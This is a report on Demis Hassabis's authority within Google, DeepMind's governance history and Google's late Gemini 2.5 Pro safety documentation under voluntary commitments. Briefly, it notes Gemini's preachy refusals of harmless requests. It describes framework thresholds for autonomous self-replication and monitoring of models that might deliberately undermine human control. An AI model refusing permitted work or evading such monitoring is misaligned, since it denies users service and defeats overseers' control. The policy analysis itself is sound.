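# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind's late safety documents: how far a subsidiary's leader can secure his company's commitments

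## The roles, the documents and the promises

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. His goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human abilities across most cognitive tasks, and he has warned for years that AI could do catastrophic harm. In March 2025, while he was the laboratory's chief executive, Google released its strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without publishing any account of its safety testing. It published the first such document 22 days later. Google had already told the American, British and South Korean governments that it would report publicly on models of this kind. The delay is odd for a laboratory whose head worries so much about safety. The limits of his job and the loose wording of the promises may each explain part of it.

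### Who answers to whom

Alphabet is the parent company of Google, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. In April 2023, Pichai created Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models, by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team inside Google. He put Hassabis in charge. Pichai's stated reason for the merger was that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (blog post quoted in Fortune, 2023).

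Hassabis's title of chief executive suggested more independence than he had. Google DeepMind is a division of Google (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025), and his superior, Pichai, could reassign his staff. In June 2025 Pichai gave the laboratory's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a second job as chief AI architect for Google's products. Kavukcuoglu then reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, reporting to Pichai (9to5Google, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, 2026).

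Google DeepMind does more than supply models to Google's product teams. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, a Google DeepMind governance body that reviewed the results of safety tests and "made release decisions". If that description is accurate, a body inside Hassabis's own unit could have held the model back, presumably even until its safety documents were ready. The card does not specify who sits on the council, whether Pichai could overrule it, or who decides when a safety document is published, all of which matter a good deal in judging Hassabis personally.

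### Release stages and safety documents

Google releases its models in experimental, preview and general availability stages. The public can often use a model at all three, although the labels suggest a progression from closed trial to open launch. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, anyone could use the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge from 25 March 2025, and the preview version of 16 April was essentially the same model. Google's own model card supports the second point, since the company took the preview model's benchmark scores from the 25 March version. A fair measure of lateness has to ignore the labels, so this report defines the publication delay as the number of days between a model's first public availability and its first published safety document.

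Three kinds of document can end that delay or add to what the public knows afterwards.

The shortest of these documents is the model card, a brief public account of a model's uses, limits, evaluations and safety results. Google's *Model Cards* traces the idea to a 2018 Google research paper and likens the cards to the nutritional information on food. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gives benchmark scores beside those of rival models, the model's knowledge cutoff (January 2025), its intended uses and a few known faults, such as a tendency to refuse harmless requests in a preachy tone.

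The safety numbers in the same card are harder to use. Google reported them as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro: violations of its content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts, by 2.1 points across several languages and by 4.2 points on images. It gave no starting rate, so a reader cannot work out how often the model still breaks the rules. Google also listed tests for severe risks among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results from them.

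A technical report is longer and more detailed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes such reports as "similar to academic papers", covering capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. According to the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google's practice in spring 2025 was to publish one technical report for each family of models and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", a phrase that set no dates. For the Gemini 2.5 family, the technical report was to come after general availability, the last of the three stages, however many people had used the model during the first two.

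Those reports bear most directly on the dangers Hassabis has warned about. They depend on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's own rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to what the tests find. Google DeepMind lists four versions, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The second was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

The policy turns on critical capability levels. A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets such levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, for large-scale manipulation of people and for the automation of AI research itself. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

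1. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each level.
2. An alert threshold, set below the critical level, leaves a margin, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous.
3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, usually with tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and safeguards against misuse.
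4. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind allows itself an exception to the first step for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. That example would be hard to stretch to cover a free public release under an experimental label. But this wording dates from April 2026, and we can't assume that it was in the version that applied a year earlier.

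Google DeepMind publishes the full results of this procedure for a particular model in a Frontier Safety Framework report, and a summary in the model card. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, the company works through scenarios in which someone might use the model to do harm, and admits that its estimates of the harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. An outside expert can challenge this reasoning. Without the report, the expert has only the company's word that the tests took place, and cannot tell how near the model came to a critical level, what safeguards the company added, or whether it had finished testing before the public got access.

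### The White House commitments

Google made its first relevant promise on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary pledges by seven companies. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the sixth, the one on documents, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

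The administration also set out what belongs in such a report:

- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limits on performance that affect where people should use the model
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave

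That list is fairly demanding. A card that named the severe-risk tests but omitted their results would satisfy it only by relying on the clause on responsible disclosure.

The words "within scope" are less clear. The commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier were the models of mid-2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. If the frontier stays fixed at that date, Gemini 2.5 Pro is plainly covered. Nolan and Kahn assume that the frontier moves, so that a company owes a report when its model beats the state of the art at the time of release, and they still conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" in scope. On that reading, the scores in Google's card leave a little room for argument. Gemini led every rival in the table on hard science questions (84.0%, against 80.2% for the next best single attempt).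 It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software repair (63.8% against 70.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on factual recall (52.9% against 62.5%). But Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet and as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the company would have found it awkward to argue that the model fell short of the frontier.

The White House text sets no publication deadline, but its stated purpose is for users to understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

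In October 2023 Google agreed to a similar voluntary code drawn up by the G7. It also included a pledge to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems. Nolan and Kahn count the code among the promises at issue too.

### The Seoul commitments

The later dispute centres on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), carries that date, and Google DeepMind (2024) wrote on 20 May of "this week's" summit. Some press reports, including Fortune (2025), mistakenly put the summit in February 2024.

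Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. The press release lists one of them as "Google / Google DeepMind" and quotes the laboratory's general counsel, Tom Lue, praising the agreement. Hassabis's unit was named alongside its parent, so he could hardly treat the commitments as a matter for head office alone.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, three of which are relevant to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

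Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life of the model, "including before deploying" it. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or home governments. The commitment to assess risks is firm, but "as appropriate" lets the company choose which evaluations to consider. Paragraph I covers only the assessment, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would have complied, though nobody outside the company could have confirmed it.

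The signatories defined an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google this means the United States, as Nolan and Kahn point out, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and had received earlier Gemini models from Google, is therefore better counted among the other external evaluators than as part of Google's home government.

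Under paragraph VII, the transparency clause, companies will provide "public transparency" on how they carry out the previous six paragraphs, which include the risk assessments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Even then, they should share the fuller detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The exceptions are wide, and the company judges first whether one applies. A company could use them to justify leaving out the details of a biological weapons test. It would be much harder to justify publishing no document at all, since a company can always publish the parts that are neither dangerous nor secret.

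Paragraph VIII is the narrowest of the three and probably the easiest to test. It commits companies to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. "If at all" means that a company may use no outsiders, but it must still say so, and one honest sentence ("no government tested this model") would arguably be enough. Because the paragraph refers to "AI models and systems" in the plural, it is unclear whether a company must give this explanation for every model or can describe its general practice once.

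The companies also affirm a list of current best practices in the opening of the Seoul text. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which repeats the heading of the sixth White House pledge almost word for word. A critic who accuses Google of failing to report publicly is relying on this passage as much as on paragraph VII.

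### Deadlines and legal force

The Seoul commitments set only one deadline, which required each company to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. Google DeepMind had published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement, so it had at least met the deadline before the promise was public. Neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments set a date for reports on individual models.

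None of these promises was legally binding. The White House described its commitments as voluntary and as a first step towards binding obligations, and PBS noted at the time that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. The Seoul text also uses the word "voluntary". PauseAI, which accuses Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, accepts that no jurisdiction enforced them. When a member of parliament asked about Google's compliance in July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025), but the commitments gave her no penalty to impose on those that did not.

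Google can therefore argue from the wording of the texts that a report published three weeks after a model's release is still a report. But the same argument would excuse a delay of a year. It is also hard to reconcile with the reason the White House gave for the pledge, because people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no model card to consult. The critics have the better case on the purpose of the promises, but on the wording they have to rely on paragraph VIII and on a reading of "public transparency" that includes publishing on time.

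## 2010 to 2022: Hassabis's concern about AGI and the search for safeguards inside Google

Years before Google made voluntary promises to governments, Hassabis and his co-founders tried to get binding ones from the company. They asked for an ethics board when they sold DeepMind in 2014, then spent years asking for a legal structure that would loosen Google's control of the laboratory. It is fairly clear what they wanted, but much less clear what Google agreed to, because the terms of the sale are secret and most people who have described the later talks did so anonymously.

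### What Hassabis said about AGI

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg, a researcher he knew from University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend. AGI was a fringe idea in 2010. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who wrote *Supremacy* (2024) about Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman, told the podcast Keen On America that a scientist who talked about AGI risked being a laughing stock. The founders set up a company because they did not think a university would pay for the computers they needed.

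Hassabis gave the fullest statement of his early views at the end of this period, in an interview with TIME. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The article also compares DeepMind's plans with ChatGPT, so some of the material must be more recent. Hassabis said that he wanted to understand the biggest questions, the kind that usually draw people to philosophy or physics, and thought that building AI "would be the fastest route" to answering some of them. He expected AGI to be "epoch-defining", wanted its benefits to reach all of humanity, and liked the idea of a universal basic income.

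He was vaguer about the dangers. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He also worried about nation states that read the published research and contributed nothing, though he declined to name any. The article also covers chemical weapons, hacking and disinformation, but as background from the reporter rather than Hassabis. Hassabis does not explain in the article how AGI might cause a catastrophe or say how likely he thought one was.

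He advised competitors against "moving fast and breaking things", a reference to Facebook's old motto. Two of DeepMind's own decisions better illustrate what he meant by caution.

In early 2022 DeepMind published research known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis said that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use the method to release stronger models without safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That argument is reasonable for a single paper, but it could justify almost any release, because in a race between laboratories somebody else nearly always knows or soon will.

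Hassabis was also holding back Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, while his staff worked on features such as citing sources. He was considering a "private beta" for sometime in 2023.

In both cases, a committee inside the laboratory weighed the risks privately, and the public heard about it only because Hassabis told a journalist. He also suggested that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing their findings so openly. A laboratory can keep a training method secret and still publish the results of its safety tests, and he may well have favoured doing both. But he did not tell TIME that a careful laboratory owes the public an account of its tests. Google later promised governments that it would give the public such an account.

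### What other people attribute to him

Alan Eustace, the Google senior vice president who led the company's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, before the sale, told TIME that Hassabis's concern was evident from their first conversation. Eustace said Hassabis wanted to understand the long-term effects on society "before the technology was invented".

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), tells a story from about the same time. Elon Musk had told Hassabis that a settlement on Mars would keep humanity safe if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI that wanted to follow Musk to Mars would build its own rocket. Both stories are recollections from years later, and Eustace was describing a purchase he had helped bring about. Still, they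 are consistent with each other and with the founders' request for safeguards when they sold.

Mallaby also says that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. If so, voicing this worry did not set Hassabis apart from his rivals, and his attempts to bind DeepMind's owner are better evidence of how seriously he took it.

His biographers also describe other motives. Olson told Keen On America that prestige drove him, and that he gave his engineers a target of two or three Nobel Prizes in ten years. According to the Publishers Weekly review of her book *Supremacy*, he founded DeepMind to find out where humans had come from and what their purpose was. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis sees himself both as a pure scientist and as Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science fiction novel who plays a pivotal part in a conflict between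 two intelligent species. The reviewer sees a tension between the two roles and notes that Mallaby doesn't resolve it. If the Ender comparison is fair, Hassabis will find it hard to threaten to leave, because he believes he must be present at the decisive moment.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 the founders needed a richer backer. The investor Peter Thiel had put in $2 million at the start, but Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners lost patience with a company that had no product. Technology companies were also offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times their salaries, according to Olson. Musk tried to buy the company, but Hassabis turned him down on the grounds that Musk had no serious computing power.

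Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. Mallaby puts the price at £400 million ($658 million), Olson at $650 million, and TIME at "some $500 million".

Facebook had offered more, about $800 million by Olson's account, but Hassabis refused. Olson told Keen On America that DeepMind wanted an ethics board with legal control over AGI, which Google would accept and Mark Zuckerberg would not. Hassabis gave TIME a milder explanation, saying that one of his reasons was that Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the acquisition.

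In Mallaby's account, Hassabis did not much like Zuckerberg and met him mainly to speed up his negotiations with Google. Over dinner Zuckerberg was thrilled by AI, so Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as thrilled by those, and Hassabis concluded that he wasn't serious about AI.

All of this could be true, but it affects how much weight to put on the refusal. If Olson is right, the founders gave up roughly $150 million for a safeguard. If Facebook was only ever a back-up plan, Hassabis gave up much less by turning it down, and the refusal is weaker evidence of his priorities.

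### The ethics board and the red lines

It would have been remarkable for a public company to accept the board that Olson describes. The board would have included outside members and had legal control of AGI once DeepMind built it. It could have refused to let Google use a system the board thought unsafe, regardless of what Google's management wanted or how well Hassabis got on with them.

Olson says the board "never actually happened". When TIME asked Hassabis to confirm or deny that it existed, he said he couldn't, because it was "all confidential". He added that DeepMind's ethics structure had "evolved" into its current form since the acquisition, which implies that an earlier structure existed. One guess that fits both accounts is that Google set up some kind of body but never gave it legal control.

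The secrecy probably did as much harm as any weakness in the terms. If the board was a condition of the sale, the sellers could presumably have gone to court when it failed to appear, but the founders would have been suing their own employer. People outside the deal could not complain because they could not read the agreement.

The other reported condition was that Google would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. The evidence for this is also limited. Hassabis's remark to TIME supports the general claim that Google accepted red lines when it bought the company, and DeepMind has published red lines against uses that include surveillance and weaponry. But neither DeepMind nor Alphabet had said publicly what legal power the laboratory had to stop its parent from crossing them. DeepMind's rules for its own work do not bind Alphabet, and Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its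 own AI principles in 2025.

By 2022 DeepMind had its own ethics body, the Institutional Review Committee. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired it, and its members came from all parts of the laboratory. When they could not agree, DeepMind's executives made the final decision. This is a sensible way for a laboratory to check its own staff, and the Chinchilla discussion suggests that DeepMind used its internal review on hard cases. But the committee offered no protection against Alphabet. TIME asked Ibrahim what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, or if someone crossed a red line. "We haven't had that issue yet," she said. Either there was no procedure for such a dispute or she did not want to describe it.

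### The talks on independence

After the sale, the founders also tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Ten people told Reuters (2025) that Hassabis and his co-founders wanted to isolate the laboratory from corporate interference, and that he spent several years trying to spin it off from Google or find a way for it to run independently.

The Wall Street Journal had broken the story in May 2021. The options DeepMind's leaders put forward included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to the summary in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The Journal's sources said the founders did not think a single corporate entity should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

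Either plan would have changed who could overrule DeepMind's managers. While Alphabet owned the whole company, it could replace anyone who refused an instruction. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have given up some of its ownership to others, who might have had a say. A non-profit structure would probably have gone further, because a non-profit has no shareholders and its directors have to serve its stated purpose. Much would have depended on unpublished details, such as who would appoint the directors and whether Google would keep the rights to DeepMind's inventions.

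Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff on a video call, according to the extract from the Journal in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He also told them that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The board the founders had asked for in 2014 would have had outside members and legal control.

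Alphabet had obvious reasons to refuse. Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future, and Alphabet had put billions of dollars into it, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Alphabet would have struggled to explain to shareholders why it had handed control of that work to a body that answered to someone else.

Hassabis had also lost his best ally, Google co-founder Larry Page. Page believed in AGI, and his father had worked on early AI. Olson told Keen On America that Page trusted Hassabis and let DeepMind go its own way. But Page handed Google to Pichai in 2015 and stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019, and Hassabis no longer had the same bond with the person in charge.

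More basically, the founders were in a weak bargaining position after the sale. In 2013 they could walk away from any of several bidders. Once Google owned the company, they could only threaten to resign, and if they had left, Google would have kept the company, its technology and the computers.

The Journal's report relied on unnamed people. Olson wrote it before she moved to Bloomberg, so her book does not independently confirm it. Reuters also quoted unnamed people, though it quoted ten of them. The accounts differ on how long the talks lasted. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* gives two years, and others say only that they went on for years.

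However, nobody involved has denied that the talks took place. Google told Reuters that DeepMind had looked for "the best structure to achieve its goals", and Hassabis did not deny the attempts when TIME raised them. The motive is less certain. Several anonymous sources told Reuters that Hassabis thought only a DeepMind free of Google's profit motive could ensure that AI was developed responsibly. Speaking to TIME, Hassabis played down any suggestion that he was worried about the existing structure. He could hardly have said anything else in public while running an Alphabet subsidiary, but that does not prove that the anonymous sources were right.

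### What Google paid for

Google has a good case that it treated DeepMind well. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google came to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research and development in London. He rejects the common British complaint that the founders sold too early, because he thinks they cunningly persuaded Californians to finance a British laboratory. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) adds that the sale gave DeepMind a cash-rich parent, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked.

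DeepMind also had a lot of freedom in how it spent the money. The best example is AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After two years the team had beaten every rival system, and the team's leader wanted to stop there because he thought the full problem was impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings and heard new ideas coming up easily, so he decided to continue and put someone else in charge. The new team solved the problem in 2020, four years after the project began, and DeepMind later gave away its predictions for nearly all known proteins. A parent company that cared only about quick returns would probably have ended the project long before that. Even Olson, who is much more critical of Google than Mallaby is, agrees that Google left DeepMind alone in the early years.

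Google did benefit from owning DeepMind, whose work included the speech generation system WaveNet, battery features for Android phones and the cooling of Google's data centres. None of this required DeepMind to run Google's main products or keep to their release schedules.

OpenAI's history also makes it doubtful that independence would have achieved what DeepMind's founders hoped. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI in 2015 as a virtuous alternative to Google, and it later took $1 billion from Microsoft. Olson argues that the cost of pursuing AGI drove both laboratories to depend on large technology companies, and that their efforts at governance "just really fell apart". An independent DeepMind would still have needed a backer to pay for its computers, and the backer would have wanted influence.

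But Google gave DeepMind room to choose its own research, not the way to restrain Google that the founders had asked for. However much scientific freedom DeepMind had, it could still have no say over what Google released. And because that freedom depended on Alphabet's goodwill, Alphabet could reduce it whenever its needs changed.

### Hassabis's authority at the end of 2022

ChatGPT changed those needs within weeks. When Mallaby visited Hassabis soon after its release and asked how he felt, Hassabis replied, "This is war," and said that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn. He had recently urged his competitors to slow down. He may have believed both things, but the second conversation suggests that he was not going to tell Google to stay out of the race.

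Hassabis had considerable formal authority inside DeepMind. As chief executive he could decide what research to pursue, and he and his executives settled the ethical disputes that the review committee could not. They could also withhold a paper or delay a chatbot such as Sparrow.

He had no comparable authority over the rest of Google. He did not run Google Brain until the 2023 merger, nor did he run the products that reached the public. Google executives held the majority on the board that reviewed DeepMind's work. Neither company had ever disclosed any legal right for Hassabis to veto a Google release or enforce the red lines of 2014. When he disagreed with Google about a product, he could try to persuade Pichai or, if that failed, resign.

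## 2023 to early 2025: Google DeepMind takes over Google's AI models

ChatGPT threatened the business that paid for DeepMind's research. In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search engine, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Over the next two years Hassabis went from directing research to supplying the models for Google's main products. He gained a good deal of influence over what Google released, and he now had deadlines to meet.

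### The merger and the new job

Pichai announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain on 20 April 2023. In Bloomberg, Alba and Love (2023) called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis presented it similarly. He wrote in a message to his staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, that the combined unit would reach the future he wanted "faster".

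He justified the need for speed partly by safety. He wrote that building ever more capable AI "safely and responsibly" meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, which required the laboratory to work with "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simplify how it made decisions. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because hard problems usually take longer to solve and a company can easily simplify decisions by letting fewer people object to them.

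Hassabis also told his staff that they would now work closely with Google's product divisions and deliver products as well as research. Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice-president of product. A new Scientific Board under Kavukcuoglu would oversee the progress and direction of the unit's research, and Hassabis would be one of five people choosing its members. A few years earlier, Hassabis himself had decided whether AlphaFold should continue.

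A late model would only have slightly hurt DeepMind's prestige before the merger, but afterwards it could delay products across Google. In October 2024 Pichai moved the team that ran the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, into Google DeepMind, which made Hassabis responsible for a consumer product as well as the models it used.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, about six weeks after the merger, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it.

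This warning was much blunter than anything Hassabis had told TIME a few months before. But he and the other signatories did not promise to slow down, to test their models in any particular way or to publish the results, so the heads of three competing laboratories could all sign without changing their plans.

Signing it so soon after asking his staff to speed up would be inconsistent only if Hassabis thought that the danger came mainly from speed. Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway, and that his own laboratory is more careful than the others, can fear extinction and still want to get there first. This belief would fit both his reaction to ChatGPT ("This is war") and his advice to competitors not to move fast and break things. It is also convenient for anyone in his position, and the heads of the other laboratories could believe just as sincerely that theirs are the careful ones.

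At Google's developer conference in May 2024, Hassabis repeated that Google DeepMind's goal was to build AGI, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*.

### Who could hold back a launch

Google has published several descriptions of the people who approve its models, and they do not quite match.

The body closest to Hassabis was the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The council evaluated projects against Google's AI Principles and was responsible for "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. An advisory role would not give it the power to stop a launch, but Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the council made release decisions.

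Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led a separate AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind (2025) said that April that the council analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures. Legg's council worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, but the company did not describe it as having any power over releases.

Google as a whole had another layer of review. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published that February, Google wrote that "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI studied a launch's test results, safeguards and risks, then made the decision. Google did not name these reviewers or explain whether they worked for Google DeepMind or for head office. A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". The executive reviewers of 2025 may have sat on this forum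 under another name, but Google does not say when the forum was created or who its members are.

Google reviewed applications separately from models. Under the 2026 arrangements, a new model went to the Launch Review forum, while the products that used it went to other forums and expert reviewers. So the leaders of the Gemini app could presumably delay their product even after the laboratory had approved the model. It's less clear that they could force the laboratory to approve a model it thought wasn't ready.

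The newsletter Big Technology reports that Pichai involved himself directly in Google's main projects and took part in reviews of both models and products. He was Hassabis's superior, so he could presumably overrule any of these bodies.

None of these descriptions mentions Hassabis, so they do not show whether he had a vote or a veto. In practice he may not have needed either. Ibrahim and King were executives of the unit he ran, and it is hard to imagine them refusing if he had asked them to hold a model until its model card was ready. Google has not explained what would have happened if Pichai had then told him to release the model.

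Hassabis might have failed to prevent a late safety document because he asked to delay the release and lost the argument, or because he never asked. The published accounts of Google's procedures don't show which happened, and the difference matters more for judging Hassabis than for judging Google.

### Pressure on the schedule

There is better evidence that Google's staff were under pressure to release models quickly. Some of the pressure came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin had stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and returned in 2023, when he came in three or four times a week, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis, at least in public, has welcomed Brin's return, calling it "fantastic".

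On 26 February 2025 Brin wrote to the Gemini team that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and described 60 hours a week as the "sweet spot" for productivity. He added that staff who did "the bare minimum to get by" could demoralise everyone else. The memo did not change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office, according to the New York Times report that Fortune cites, but the engineers would have given it more weight because Brin had co-founded the company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro just under four weeks later.

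Brin also complained about safeguards, telling staff to stop "building nanny products" and to trust users more because filters had overrun Google's AI products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. He had a point, since Google admits that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives preachy refusals. Filters that block innocent questions are also different from tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and Brin was not asking anyone to skip those tests. Still, the memo offered little support for a safety reviewer who wanted another two weeks.

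Other accounts suggest that some reviewers had already lost such arguments. An unnamed Google employee told Big Technology that "lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore" and that "things shipped". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, cites a March 2025 WIRED article that described Google hurrying its product testing. Several reviewers had resigned because they felt the company had not fully dealt with their concerns about launches.

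Big Technology's source was anonymous and did not specify which reviews had stopped. WIRED also found that Google's trust and safety teams had added new roles after the complaints. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google claimed to have carried out more than 500 reviews under its AI Principles that year, over twice as many as the year before. The reports and Google's figure could both be right, since a company launching far more products can do more reviews in total and spend less time on each.

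Pichai may have made Google both faster and more careful. According to Big Technology, he compressed the process for Google's big annual launches into a series of six-week sprints, yet the company made fewer embarrassing mistakes in 2025 than in 2024. Insiders credited the tone he took after the failures of 2024, when Google's image generator produced racially diverse Nazis and its search engine suggested eating rocks. Any user could photograph those mistakes and post them online. If staff hurried a test for dangerous capabilities, or put off writing up the results, there would have been no embarrassing output for outsiders to see. Public embarrassment would therefore push Google to improve its products, but not necessarily its safety documents.

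### The first two versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Hassabis had a clearer part in the rules for those tests. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists seven people who led its development, including Hassabis, Legg, King and the general counsel, Tom Lue. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced it in the blog post *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The company published the framework on 17 May 2024 and aimed to put it fully into practice by early 2025.

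Version 1.0 set seven critical capability levels covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI research. A model would reach the level for autonomy if it could acquire money or other resources on its own and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented computers. It would reach the lower of two levels for AI research if it could greatly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms.

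The early warning evaluations already had a safety margin, and version 1.0 gave its size as either a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines a model's size, its data, its computing power and improvements in algorithms) or three months of further fine-tuning. For example, if the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, staff set the tests so that a model passes them while it is still that far short of giving such help. They aim to repeat the tests each time a model has advanced by that margin.

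If the margin is right, a model that does not pass today will not reach the critical level before staff test it again. A sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, so the interval is quite generous. The weak point is the difficulty of the tests, because staff must judge how close a model is to an ability no model has yet shown.

This timetable was based on the model's development and was not directly tied to its release, so the company could in principle launch a model between two rounds of tests and rely on the margin.

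Some outside readers thought the whole policy was too modest. One early response on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Another commentary, *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, welcomed the levels for AI research but said the company would also have to check for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added those risks. Google DeepMind also lowered the speed-up in its AI research example from threefold to twofold, though it now measured overall AI progress against the rates of 2020 to 2024. It recommended how securely a company should guard a model's weights at each critical level. A new section dealt with models that might deliberately undermine human control. For the first level of this ability, the company proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the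 second, it said that monitoring would no longer be enough and that it was still researching what to do.

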